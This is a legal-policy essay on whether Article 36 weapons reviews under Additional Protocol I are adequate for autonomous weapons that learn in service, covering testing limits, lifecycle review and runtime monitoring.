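# Are Article 36 weapons reviews adequate for autonomous weapons that learn?

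## What an Article 36 review is and what it decides

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. Each state has its own lawyers do this in an Article 36 review. Reviews are based on the assumption that a weapon will behave in the field as it did when it was reviewed. An autonomous weapon may behave differently if its software keeps learning or if it encounters surroundings in which it was never tested. Whether Article 36 reviews are adequate for such weapons depends first on what a review decides about any weapon.

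The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The relevant law is chiefly international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict. The article gives no procedure for the review. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* by Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) is the standard account of how to conduct one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, published it after government experts from ten countries had commented on drafts.

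### The terms of the article

Under Article 36, a weapon is new to a state that is acquiring it for the first time, even if other armies have used it for decades. An existing weapon can also need another review if a modification alters its function or the state joins a treaty that affects the weapon.

"Weapon" covers arms of every kind, lethal or not. "Means" includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Lavender is an Israeli system that marks suspected militants in Gaza as possible targets. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts it as a means of warfare even though human officers make the final decision. Software that helps a ship navigate does not count as a means. A "method" is the general way a force uses its weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or sending out drones in swarms. Some states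 review a narrower range, and the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

The duty covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so it runs from the first concept to the final purchase. Lawand and colleagues advise a review at each stage, and always before the state signs a production or purchase contract. The reason for reviewing early is partly financial, since procurement can take years and a late finding of illegality leaves the state with a weapon it cannot use. A state buying a weapon cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or on another state's review.

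The reviewer must decide whether using the weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Poison is unlawful however it is used. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier could turn it on civilians, and the reviewer does not have to foresee that misuse. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol limits the review to the weapon's "normal or expected use", meaning the circumstances in which the state plans to use it. This limit works only if somebody has stated what the expected use is and the weapon then behaves in that use as the tests indicated it would.

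### How a review proceeds

The reviewer first decides whether Article 36 applies, which depends on whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare and whether it is new. The reviewer then checks whether treaties or customary law specifically ban or restrict that type of weapon. They ban some types outright, including chemical weapons, biological weapons and lasers designed to blind, and a weapon of a banned type fails the review at this step.

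If no specific ban settles the matter, the reviewer turns to the general rules that apply to every weapon. One prohibits weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It protects combatants, and many states read it as a ban on injury out of proportion to the military advantage. Another prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as IHL requires. A third prohibits widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Where no rule covers the weapon, Lawand and colleagues say the reviewer should consider the Martens clause, an old treaty provision that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, sets out the same sequence but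 notes that some lawyers treat the clause as a test that a weapon can fail, while others treat it as guidance on how the law should develop.

The reviewer must consider a weapon's expected use when applying the general rules, because hardly any weapon is indiscriminate regardless of how it is used. The reviewer needs evidence about how accurate and reliable the targeting mechanism is, how large an area the weapon covers, and whether its users can control its effects in time and space. The reviewer also needs medical data on the likely wounds. If the evidence is thin, the reviewer should have the power to order tests.

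American lawyers ask much the same questions in a different order. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, summarise the process in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Under the Department of Defense Law of War Manual, the lawyers first ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If the answer to all three is no, they then consider restrictions on its use and may recommend training or rules of engagement.

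A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. If an air force expects to use a large air-dropped bomb with a wide blast only against warships on the open sea, the reviewer may well approve it as it stands. If the air force also expects to use it on land, the blast becomes a legal problem, because a crew could hardly attack a military target among civilians with it and stay within the law. Lawand and colleagues use a similar weapon as their example. For use on land, the reviewer would attach a condition, such as a ban on dropping the bomb near towns, and the military would write it into the rules of engagement. The reviewer could also demand a change to the bomb before approving it. If trials show that the bomb falls so wildly that no crew could direct it at a particular objective, the reviewer would refuse approval, and development should stop as a matter of law.

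In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja describe the product of a review as, in effect, legal advice within a larger procurement decision. Advice that the expected use is unlawful should override every other consideration, but officials who are advised that it is lawful may still reject the weapon on technical, strategic or ethical grounds.

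Sources differ on how much lawful use a weapon needs in order to pass. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, sets a low bar, reading Article 36 as barring a capability that is inherently unlawful or that a state cannot use lawfully in at least certain circumstances. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets a higher one for autonomous weapons, which it says must be capable of lawful use in all of the normal or expected circumstances under the ban on indiscriminate weapons. In practice, conditions on a weapon's use can close much of the gap. Each condition narrows the circumstances in which the state may expect to use the weapon, until lawful use in some circumstances is nearly the same as lawful use in all the expected ones. The review then relies heavily on the conditions and on the weapon staying within them.

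### Autonomous weapons and two kinds of learning

Even after a favourable review, each attack with the weapon must comply with targeting law, the IHL rules on particular attacks. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at military objectives, combatants, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible steps to check the target and minimise harm to civilians. With a howitzer, people apply these rules shortly before firing, so the reviewer can leave most of these judgements to them.

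Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors compare what they detect with a target profile, such as the radar signature of a missile, and a match triggers the strike. The user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. Such weapons do not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC classes landmines, ships' close-in defence systems and certain loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, as autonomous weapons. Apart from mines, militaries have mostly used these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, where civilians are absent and an operator can intervene.

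Because nobody chooses the individual target, the reviewer cannot leave targeting law to the moment of firing. Boulanin holds that a review of an autonomous weapon should also consider whether the system can comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The ICRC puts the duty on people, holding that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make while active would be lawful. On both views, someone has to predict how the weapon will behave, and that prediction matters far more than it did for the howitzer.

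Learning complicates the prediction, and it comes in two forms. In offline learning, training ends before the weapon is fielded, and the software stays fixed until people update it. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy put tyres on its tanks, the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognised the tanks as military objectives, and the other side had to update the software. Retraining the system on pictures of tanks with tyres and then sending out a fixed new version is offline learning, however quickly engineers do it.

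In situ learning, also called online learning, continues while the weapon is in service and changes its behaviour without a human update. For example, a drone might revise its model of a tank after each sortie, using whatever its cameras recorded. Two such drones could leave the factory identical, serve on different fronts, and within months differ in what they identify as a tank. A review of one of them on the day of delivery would not cover the current behaviour of either.

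### Who is bound, and who reviews

Jevglevskaja counted 174 parties to the Protocol and 22 states outside it, among them the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran. Far fewer states carry out reviews. By 2006, nine had confirmed to the ICRC that they did. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, put the number of states with a formal review mechanism at fewer than 20 when it launched Boulanin's report in 2015, and Buchan still cites that figure in 2026.

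Jevglevskaja's own count is slightly higher, at least twenty. To the ICRC's nine she adds Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, where she interviewed the reviewing authorities. She counts the other seven, Argentina, Denmark, Mexico, Russia, Italy, Finland and Israel, largely because they told other governments that they comply, or how they review, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Such assurances are weaker evidence than a published procedure, though Denmark did publish its regulation in 2018. Even if one accepts every assurance, two of the twenty are outside the Protocol, which leaves eighteen of its 174 parties, or about one in ten. Some of the rest may depend on reviews by other states, which Lawand and colleagues say a buyer may not do.

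The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, but both review weapons as a matter of policy. The American programme dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol was adopted. Israel has called legal reviews the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but it has not accepted that Article 36 obliges it to conduct them.

States outside the Protocol might still have a duty to review weapons under customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from the general practice of states when they accept that practice as law. Very wide membership of a treaty can be evidence of custom, but Buchan sees difficulties with that argument here. Most parties to the Protocol probably do not comply with Article 36, and the practice of non-party states, which deserves particular weight, gives the argument little support. The United States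 has expressly denied that the article reflects custom.

The ICRC also bases a general duty on Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. It argues that a state cannot do so without reviewing its new weapons. Buchan partly agrees. He reads the common article as requiring a review only before fielding and only against IHL, while Article 36 also covers the study and development of a weapon and requires review against all the international law that binds the state. If he is right, the dispute over custom matters less for a weapon about to be fielded than for one still being studied or developed.

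No outside body checks any of these reviews. While states were drafting the Protocol, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons. As Goussac and Liivoja recount, the proposal won little support, and the treaty instead requires states to conduct their own reviews. States have not agreed on standards for conducting them. Parties must tell one another about their procedures, but they need not disclose their findings, and governments often classify their reviews on security grounds. But Lawand and colleagues reported in 2006 that at least four states applied their freedom-of-information laws to review decisions, and that most American reports were unclassified. Those laws make exceptions for sensitive material, though, and information about a new autonomous weapon is likely to count as sensitive.

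States have begun to discuss with each other how they conduct reviews. Fourteen did so at a British forum in 2015, according to the UK government (2016). *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, where officials presented their national practices. These meetings cover methods, but states mostly keep their findings on particular weapons private, so outsiders have little means of telling a thorough review from a perfunctory one, whether the weapon is a rifle or a drone that learns.

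## Why one review before fielding may fail for a weapon that learns or meets new conditions

A state can review a weapon thoroughly and still be wrong about how it will behave a year later. Critics who think one review before fielding is too little for an autonomous weapon rely on an argument with four premises:

1. A reviewer must be able to anticipate the weapon's behaviour in its normal or expected use.
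2. An autonomous weapon performs targeting functions, so the review must cover targeting law, and states have not agreed how well a machine must perform.
3. The weapon's behaviour depends on what it learns later and on surroundings that were absent from its training and tests.
4. Tests cannot cover every combination of circumstances, and a passed test does not show why an opaque system passed.

The critics conclude that a single review before fielding cannot establish whether the weapon's use will be lawful. Whether this follows from their four premises depends on what an adequate review must establish. If it only has to assess one version of the weapon soundly in stated conditions, all four premises could be true and the conclusion still false. If it has to establish that the weapon's use will be lawful throughout its service, the conclusion is hard to avoid.

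### How far a reviewer must be able to predict the weapon

To judge a weapon in its expected use, a reviewer must know roughly what it will do there. The ICRC infers from this that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable to the reviewer. It also links this requirement to the ban on indiscriminate weapons, because it considers using a weapon equivalent to firing blindly if users cannot understand, predict or explain its output. The ICRC adds that machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation may make the weapon indiscriminate by nature.

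Governments have discussed a somewhat looser test. The ICRC cites a 2021 paper by the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that has drafted elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The paper called for reviewers to fully understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and to have "sufficient confidence" about its effects in expected use. Sufficient confidence is a familiar standard. A reviewer of an artillery shell does not need to know why one round fell long if trials show how widely the rounds scatter.

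By that standard a weapon could be predictable without being explainable. Buchan objects that if nobody can explain why a system distinguished combatants from civilians so well in its tests, its compliance may be more luck than judgement. His objection matters most when the weapon is used in conditions unlike those of its tests. A drone might, for example, recognise every tank in its spring trials because all the tanks stood in churned mud, which its software had learned to detect. A reviewer who knew this would expect the drone to miss tanks on tarmac and perhaps to attack muddy tractors, but one who had only the test scores would approve it. The scores might be enough for a ship's missile defence over open sea, where conditions in service closely resemble those of the trials.

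A reviewer needs to predict the weapon's behaviour, but how much explanation this takes depends on how much the conditions of use will differ from the test conditions. The ICRC demands all three qualities in every case, but this is its own reading of the law, and some states would accept less.

### How accurate the weapon must be

Once a review covers targeting law, the reviewer has to decide how many mistakes are too many. Boulanin cites the specialists Backstrom and Henderson, who hold in *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) that no single pass/fail test can settle a weapon's reliability, because a test yields only an estimate with a margin of error. Boulanin says that whether it would be enough for a system to identify the correct target 80 per cent of the time depends on the intended use, the type of target, the expected effect and the surroundings.

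The 80 per cent figure also does not measure how often the system mistakes something else for a lawful target, which is what a lawyer most needs to know. If a weapon fires only at tanks, missing one in five makes it inefficient. Attacking one bus in twenty would be a legal problem wherever there are buses, even if the weapon also found every tank.

The standards that apply to people do not include a numerical threshold. Backstrom and Henderson found three such standards. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the attacker could reasonably believe that a normally civilian object was serving a military purpose. Rules of engagement in at least two states require reasonable certainty. Under a handbook of model rules from San Remo, commanders can require identification by sight or by specified technical means. A state could require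 a machine to do at least as well as a trained human operator. It could instead base the threshold on the harm an error would cause, making it stricter for a weapon used near a town than for one used at sea, but states have not agreed on either approach.

Proportionality is harder still, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Backstrom and Henderson call compliance with rules of this kind "part art and not just pure science". In 2015 Boulanin reported that no existing weapon could make the comparison by itself. Designers can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing targets that are plainly military. One munition that Backstrom and Henderson describe could detect a tank, ignore it as a low priority and keep searching until it found a mobile missile launcher. Software can identify a launcher fairly easily, but an ambulance that the enemy is misusing as a command post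 would be much harder to identify.

Defenders of these weapons reply that people and older weapons make mistakes too. In the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), a committee member remarked that a human being is sometimes as likely as a machine to get it wrong. Boulanin, a witness at the same session, said that military planners value machines whose performance does not suffer from fatigue, boredom, hunger or fear. Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told the committee that nobody had yet demonstrated the supposed gains in accuracy. Wood replies differently in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, arguing that critics go wrong by considering only the reliability of the system itself. His complaint is fair, because the number of mistakes in a war also depends on where people send the weapon.

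On this reply, a review is adequate if it shows that the weapon does no worse than the soldier or shell it replaces. That standard is reasonable, but to apply it a reviewer needs the machine's error rate in the conditions where the soldier would have fought, and critics doubt that anyone can supply it. A thousand drones running the same software also share its faults and could all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas soldiers mostly misjudge one at a time. When another member of the committee asked whether a bayonet that bends raises the same problem, Ovink answered that a bayonet can fail in only a few ways, and that its user can foresee them and react.

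Without an agreed standard, each state can still conduct a review by setting its own threshold, but two careful states could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

### A changed weapon and changed surroundings

A weapon's behaviour can depart from its tests because the weapon has changed or because its surroundings have. The two problems have different remedies.

A weapon that learns in the field changes after it has been reviewed. To approve it only once, a reviewer would have to foresee what it will encounter, what it will learn from each encounter, and whether everything it might then do would be lawful. That may be feasible if the designers allow very little learning, such as letting the weapon correct its aim for wind but not alter what it treats as a target. If the weapon revises its target recognition in combat, against an enemy who is trying to deceive it, probably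 no one could make that forecast. The difficulty remains even if the weapon's goal is fixed. A drone whose goal is always to destroy tanks could learn that it hits more of them by flying in low over rooftops, which puts the people underneath at greater risk.

There is little public evidence for the usual reply that militaries freeze the software before they use it. The ICRC's 2026 account of military practice identifies no fielded weapon that learns in situ, though it does not rule one out. In March 2023 Boulanin told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that he expected any learning system to gather data on a mission, and people to upload the data afterwards and retest the system before using it again. He thought commanders would not want a weapon that might learn something unpredictable. He also noted that developers of loitering munitions in the 1990s had intended them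 to be fully autonomous, but that newer versions let an operator abort the attack. His testimony offers an expert's expectation and a sign of what militaries prefer, but it does not show that every fielded weapon is frozen.

If the software is frozen, the review is adequate in that it still describes the weapon in service. Boulanin distinguished adapting from learning. Frozen software can adapt, because engineers can program a weapon in advance to behave differently in bad weather or when civilians are present, and the reviewer can examine each response. If the weapon learns in the field, he said, some lawyers would call it inherently unlawful, because only a new review could show that it had not become indiscriminate. Many lawyers therefore propose repeated reviews.

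Freezing a weapon's software does not address changes in its surroundings, and it can make those changes more dangerous because the weapon cannot adjust to them. In the symposium scenario, the enemy put tyres on its tanks, and weapons that had not changed failed to recognise the tanks.

Engineers faced this problem long before current AI. Backstrom and Henderson cite a 2008 report by an American defence task force, which found that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable in the field. Developers had assessed their algorithms on "unrealistic controlled data". Small differences can matter as much as large ones. Ovink told the committee that a few stickers on a stop sign can make a self-driving car interpret it completely differently. In war, an enemy would look for such weaknesses. Buchan describes how someone could alter a school bus so that a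 system mistook it for a military transport.

The legal status of a target can also change while its appearance stays the same. A lorry that carries shells in the morning might carry families in the afternoon. Software that correctly recognised the lorry both times would still direct an unlawful attack in the afternoon, and no test of its recognition would have revealed the problem. For this reason, the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets whose classification will probably remain stable between activation and strike.

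### What a clean test record proves

Suppose engineers run 3,000 independent trials of a weapon and it makes no errors. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the weapon errs in no more than about one encounter in a thousand. This conclusion applies only to the version they tested, in the conditions of the trials.

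Now suppose that 10% of the weapon's encounters in service come from a setting that the trials left out, such as a town at dusk, and that its error rate there is 5%. The overall rate could then be as high as

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

or about 0.6%, which is six times what the tests suggested. In 10,000 encounters the reviewer would have expected at most about 10 errors. The actual number could be about 59, of which 50 would occur in the town. The software has not changed at all.

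If the software has changed since the trials, the 0.1% bound no longer applies, even in the conditions that the engineers tested. The new version may well be better, but the engineers ran the 3,000 trials on the old one. They must either test again or show that the change could not have affected the result.

More trials of the same kind would hardly help. With 30,000 error-free trials, the bound would fall to 0.01%, but the overall error rate could still be about 0.5%, because nearly all the errors come from the town. In the town, 59 trials would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one error. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit corporation, advises testers to cover the full range of operating conditions and to avoid simple averages.

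Testing across the full range of conditions is difficult. If ten features of the surroundings matter, such as light, terrain and weather, and each can take four values, there are more than a million combinations. Running 59 trials of each would take nearly 62 million trials. Testers can avoid many of these trials by estimating how each feature affects performance. In one of the institute's case studies, testers of a radar that locates enemy artillery could not control all the conditions, but analysts used regression, a standard statistical method, to find what had degraded the radar's performance in several operating modes. Such methods suit equipment whose performance declines gradually as conditions worsen, but they are less reliable for software that a small change, such as a few stickers, can mislead.

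Testing a real system also involves more than counting errors. According to Boulanin, engineers must test the sensors and the software separately and then test the whole system, which may depend on satellites and ground radars that can also fail. The software may have millions of lines of code. In 2015 he reported that nobody had found a reliable way to test weapons with advanced autonomy, and that few states could afford the existing tests. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found in *Article 36 Reviews* that cyberwarfare, AI and robotics, and human enhancement posed similar challenges for reviewers, so the difficulty is not limited to weapons that learn.

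Later accounts describe much the same problem. Ovink told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that it was unclear whether any proven method existed for testing systems that may respond differently to the same test. Goussac and Liivoja wrote for the Lieber Institute in 2025 that assessing a system's reliability can be difficult, "if not impossible", without an explanation of how it gets from input to output. Tests therefore cannot be exhaustive. That was also true for rifles, but a reviewer could be much more confident that a rifle's test results would hold on a new battlefield.

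### Restricting or refusing the weapon

If a weapon is reliable only in some conditions, the reviewer can limit approval to those conditions. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous ground vehicle with a machine gun that, in tests, distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable terrain in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on unstable terrain in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only when it can comply with the principle of distinction. In evidence to the Lords, Boulanin suggested other limits, such as letting a munition loiter for ten minutes instead of three hours, or fencing off the area a weapon guards.

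According to this reply, a review is adequate if it identifies limits within which the weapon is lawful. Such limits can achieve more than much more testing would. If commanders in the numerical example kept the weapon out of towns entirely, the bound would return to 0.1%. If one encounter in a hundred still took place in a town, the overall rate could be about 0.15%.

The limits work only if the reviewer knows which conditions matter. Buchan's reviewer knows about speed and terrain because the tests included fast driving on rough ground. Commanders must also be able to tell whether the conditions are met. They can easily check the weather, but they may not notice that local buses have a colour scheme new to the software. The conditions must then last until the weapon strikes, but rain can begin after it has left. If the vehicle learns in service, it may become unreliable in conditions where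 it used to be safe, while the commander is still using the old checklist.

The reviewer can also restrict or reject a weapon. Buchan argues that technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to confine the weapon to defensive use or stable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. If those measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may find that the weapon cannot be used lawfully. The ICRC likewise expects a rigorous review to stop unacceptable weapons, though it also wants a treaty to ban unpredictable ones.

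On this view, a review is adequate if it stops every unlawful weapon, even if it also rejects some that would have been lawful. The critics' premises then become reasons to reject the weapon and no longer show that the review has failed. This is the best answer the critics have received about weapons with open-ended learning in the field, because a reviewer can reject such a weapon on the ground that nobody can forecast everything it might learn.

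The answer relies on reviewers treating doubt as a reason not to approve the weapon, but Article 36 does not require them to. A reviewer with inconclusive evidence might instead report that nothing shows the weapon's use would be prohibited. Goussac and Liivoja note that militaries are under pressure to buy and field AI faster, which makes that finding more tempting.

Reviewers must also realise that they cannot predict how the weapon will behave. This is fairly obvious when its learning is open-ended, but much less so when a weapon that no longer learns has passed 3,000 trials without an error and nobody thought to test it in a town at dusk.

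## Reviewing a weapon throughout its service life

A reviewer who cannot forecast what a weapon will learn can refuse to approve it, but many lawyers would rather approve it provisionally and examine it again later. They propose lifecycle review, which begins while engineers are still designing the weapon and continues or recurs while it is in service. Article 36 covers only the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a "new" weapon, and a drone in its second year at the front is past all four stages. The article therefore requires another review only if the drone has changed enough to count as a new weapon.

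### When a changed weapon counts as new

The ICRC holds that a state must review an autonomous weapon again if its functioning changes, for example through machine learning, in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets. On this view, the duty applies whether an engineer rewrote the software or the weapon adjusted itself. In a 2016 document that Buchan quotes, the British Ministry of Defence made a broader promise to review a system again after "any change" in its use or capability.

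The American rule is narrower. McKee and Colclough explain for the Lieber Institute that, under the US Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), the original legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. Army lawyers at headquarters must then review the weapon again. As they describe it, the rule concerns changes made by soldiers, and it is unclear whether a weapon that alters itself would trigger a new review.

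The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, also calls for a new review when a cyber weapon changes significantly, but not for minor changes that do not alter its operational effects. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano suggest that states could use this standard for AI, though they concede that the line between significant and minor changes is hard to define.

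Buchan adopts much the same test. In his view, an existing weapon becomes new only if it undergoes a material change, which the reviewer must judge case by case. For example, software that defends a state's own networks would need a new review if programmers altered it to pursue attackers into enemy networks, but a drone that engineers made smaller and lighter to save fuel would not. He concludes that states need not review AI weapons continuously. Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews instead extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception through acquisition and service. Buchan cites the guide and a 2023 article by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders as examples of the view he rejects.

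Buchan's reading of Article 36 is convincing, because a duty to review new weapons can hardly apply every day to one that has stayed the same. But it is harder to apply to a weapon that learns in service. Engineers who modify a weapon can call the lawyers, but a weapon may modify itself without anyone noticing. So even if Buchan is right that the law requires a new review only after a material change, a state needs to monitor a learning weapon continuously to know when a review is due. This is close to what Australia plans for weapons in service.

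Reviewers also need to compare the weapon with the version they approved, because comparing each version only with the previous one can miss gradual changes. Suppose a drone reduces the distance it keeps between its targets and civilians by two metres on each sortie. No single change looks material, but after fifty sorties the drone is attacking targets a hundred metres closer to civilians than the approved version did.

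A rule that requires a new review only when the weapon changes does not help if an unchanged weapon fails in conditions nobody foresaw. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, gives a hypothetical example. During a month-long operation, autonomous drones kill several civilians because the pattern on the civilians' traditional clothing misleads the software when seen from one particular angle. Testers had included regional clothing in their trials but had not found this fault. Several platoons report similar incidents. Neither the drone nor its intended use has changed, so it is hard to call it a new weapon.

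Kwik accepts that the first deaths may be accidental. He argues that militaries can prevent many later ones if platoons report what happened, analysts look for the cause and commanders adapt. He offers this as best practice, not as a binding legal duty. But the first reports would show that the evidence behind the original approval was incomplete, and a commander who had read them could not ignore them when taking precautions in the next attack.

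### How reviews would continue in service

Lifecycle review starts while the weapon is still being designed. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that the traditional method is not enough for these weapons and that lawyers must be more involved in studying and developing them. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, divides the process into three stages. Lawyers first tell the designers what the state's legal obligations are. They then determine whether the weapon is lawful before the military uses it in armed conflict, and afterwards monitor its legality in service.

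Copeland would add a "functional review" to the traditional steps. For each task that targeting law governs, such as telling a soldier from a farmer, the reviewer decides what standard the weapon must meet. Testers then run the weapon through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. These tests may show that it can perform the task lawfully in one situation but not in another. The reviewer also decides how much human control the weapon needs. Copeland wrote in March 2024 that Australia would try out this step over the next 12 to 24 months.

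For weapons that learn in service, some lawyers propose a limited certificate. The state would approve the weapon only for certain scenarios and acknowledge that its tests had not covered everything. It would then rely on runtime monitoring, which automatically checks that the weapon stays within set limits during operation. Developers would report the weapon's performance to the reviewing authority, which could reassess it or order corrections. Dustin Lewis suggested on the ICRC's blog in 2019 that reviewers should consider beforehand whether such monitoring is feasible and whether they can set thresholds for deactivating the weapon or reviewing it again. A US Senate bill (2026) would similarly require routine testing of deployed autonomous systems "across their entire life cycles" and a way for operators to deactivate any system that showed unintended or illegal behaviour.

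Monitoring works best for what sensors can measure directly. It can stop a weapon that leaves its approved area or flies for too long. If the monitoring system and the weapon rely on the same camera, the system cannot detect whether the people in a lorry are soldiers any better than the weapon can. An alarm that sounds after a strike comes too late for the people the weapon hit. Some weapons, such as a loitering munition that destroys itself along with its target while the enemy is jamming its radio, may send back no data.

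Boulanin and Verbruggen suggested in 2017 that a system could report on its own learning throughout its life, so that its user would know whether it might need a new legal review. The report would have to be in terms that a lawyer can use. A neural network could easily report that ten million of its internal numbers had shifted slightly, but a lawyer couldn't tell from that whether the weapon had become more likely to attack a bus. It would be more useful to rerun a fixed set of test images after each change and list those the software now classifies differently.

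The last element is the field review, in which lawyers and technical experts examine the weapon in service at set intervals or after a change. Sanders and Copeland would use these reviews for small operational changes.

### What each review must cover

Periodic review is hard to reconcile with the purpose of Article 36, which is to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. If a drone learns a new behaviour four weeks before its next review, it will operate for those four weeks in a way that nobody has reviewed. Legal scholars who accept reviews after fielding therefore require each review to cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably learn before the next one. If every review meets this condition, the series as a whole satisfies Article 36.

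The scholars state the condition in words, and the notation below is not theirs. For review number *k*, let

- *B*ₖ be the set of behaviours the weapon already has,
- *L*ₖ be the set of behaviours it might reasonably learn before review *k* + 1, and
- *A*ₖ be the set of behaviours that the reviewer has assessed and found lawful in the weapon's expected use.

The condition is then

*B*ₖ ∪ *L*ₖ ⊆ *A*ₖ.

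In other words, everything the weapon does now or might learn to do before the next review must be among the behaviours the reviewer has found lawful. If the software is frozen, *L*ₖ is empty, and the condition is the same as for an ordinary review. If the weapon can learn almost anything, *L*ₖ will include unlawful behaviour, such as attacking buses. The only solution is then to make *L*ₖ smaller, because unlawful behaviour can never belong in *A*ₖ, however thorough the review.

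One way to do so is to review the weapon more often, which helps if it learns gradually but not if an afternoon of fighting can change what it treats as a target. The other way is to restrict what the weapon can do, whatever it learns. Engineers could define a set *G* of permitted actions and block all others. If *G* ⊆ *A*ₖ, the weapon meets the condition however its software changes within those limits, so the reviewer can concentrate on the limits.

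Such limits are reliable only if learning cannot affect them. Engineers can confine a weapon to a marked area of open sea for two hours, because its learning need not change how it measures position and time. A rule against firing within 200 metres of a civilian gives less protection, because the weapon must first recognise the civilian. If it has learned to classify farm workers as soldiers, it can apply the rule and still kill them. A weapon might therefore safely learn to steer better, while its recognition of people stays fixed until a reviewer approves a new version.

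### When better performance needs a new review

The same scholars would exempt some learning from further review. They distinguish optimisation, in which a weapon finds a better way to pursue a fixed goal, from modification, which goes further. In their example, a weapon that locates and shoots targets learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target. Its goal is unchanged, so it needs no new review as long as the improvement does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. It would need one if what it learned increased the danger to civilians or exposed them to a different kind of danger.

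A harder case is a weapon that learns to hit more often by firing at targets closer to civilians. Suppose it used to wait until its target was at least 200 metres from the nearest civilian. It learns that vehicles slow down near houses and begins firing when civilians are only 80 metres from the target, which raises its hit rate from 50% to 80%. Judged by its goal alone, this change is optimisation. Under the scholars' proviso, it is a modification if it increases the danger to civilians. The scholars also suggest that engineers could prevent a weapon from learning to do this.

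Whether the danger has increased can depend on how one measures it. Suppose each shot's chance of harming a civilian has risen from 1% to 1.2%, but the average number of shots the weapon needs to hit its target has fallen from 2 to 1.25. The risk for each target hit has then fallen from about 2% to 1.5%. A lawyer who treats every shot as a separate attack would ask for a new review, while one who treats the whole engagement as a single attack might see an improvement for both civilians and the army.

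The state therefore still has to make a legal judgement when it uses this distinction, because someone must choose the measure before software can sort its own changes into the two kinds. It is safer to make that choice in advance and to fix a minimum distance that learning cannot alter. The weapon could then not adopt a change that improved its hit rate by reducing that distance until a reviewer had considered what the change meant for civilians.

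### The cost of reviewing weapons that learn separately

Periodic reviews also take a great deal of labour if each weapon learns by itself. Suppose an army has 200 drones that learn separately, and a review team needs two days to examine each of them every 30 days. The work comes to 400 team-days in every 30, and

400 / 30 ≈ 13.3,

so the army needs about 14 teams working every day. If the teams have weekends off, it needs about 19. At any moment about 13 of the drones are with the reviewers and not at the front. If the drones learn so fast that the interval has to fall to 15 days, the army needs 27 teams even without weekends. Each team must include people who understand both the law and the software, and they must be able to reach the drones during a war.

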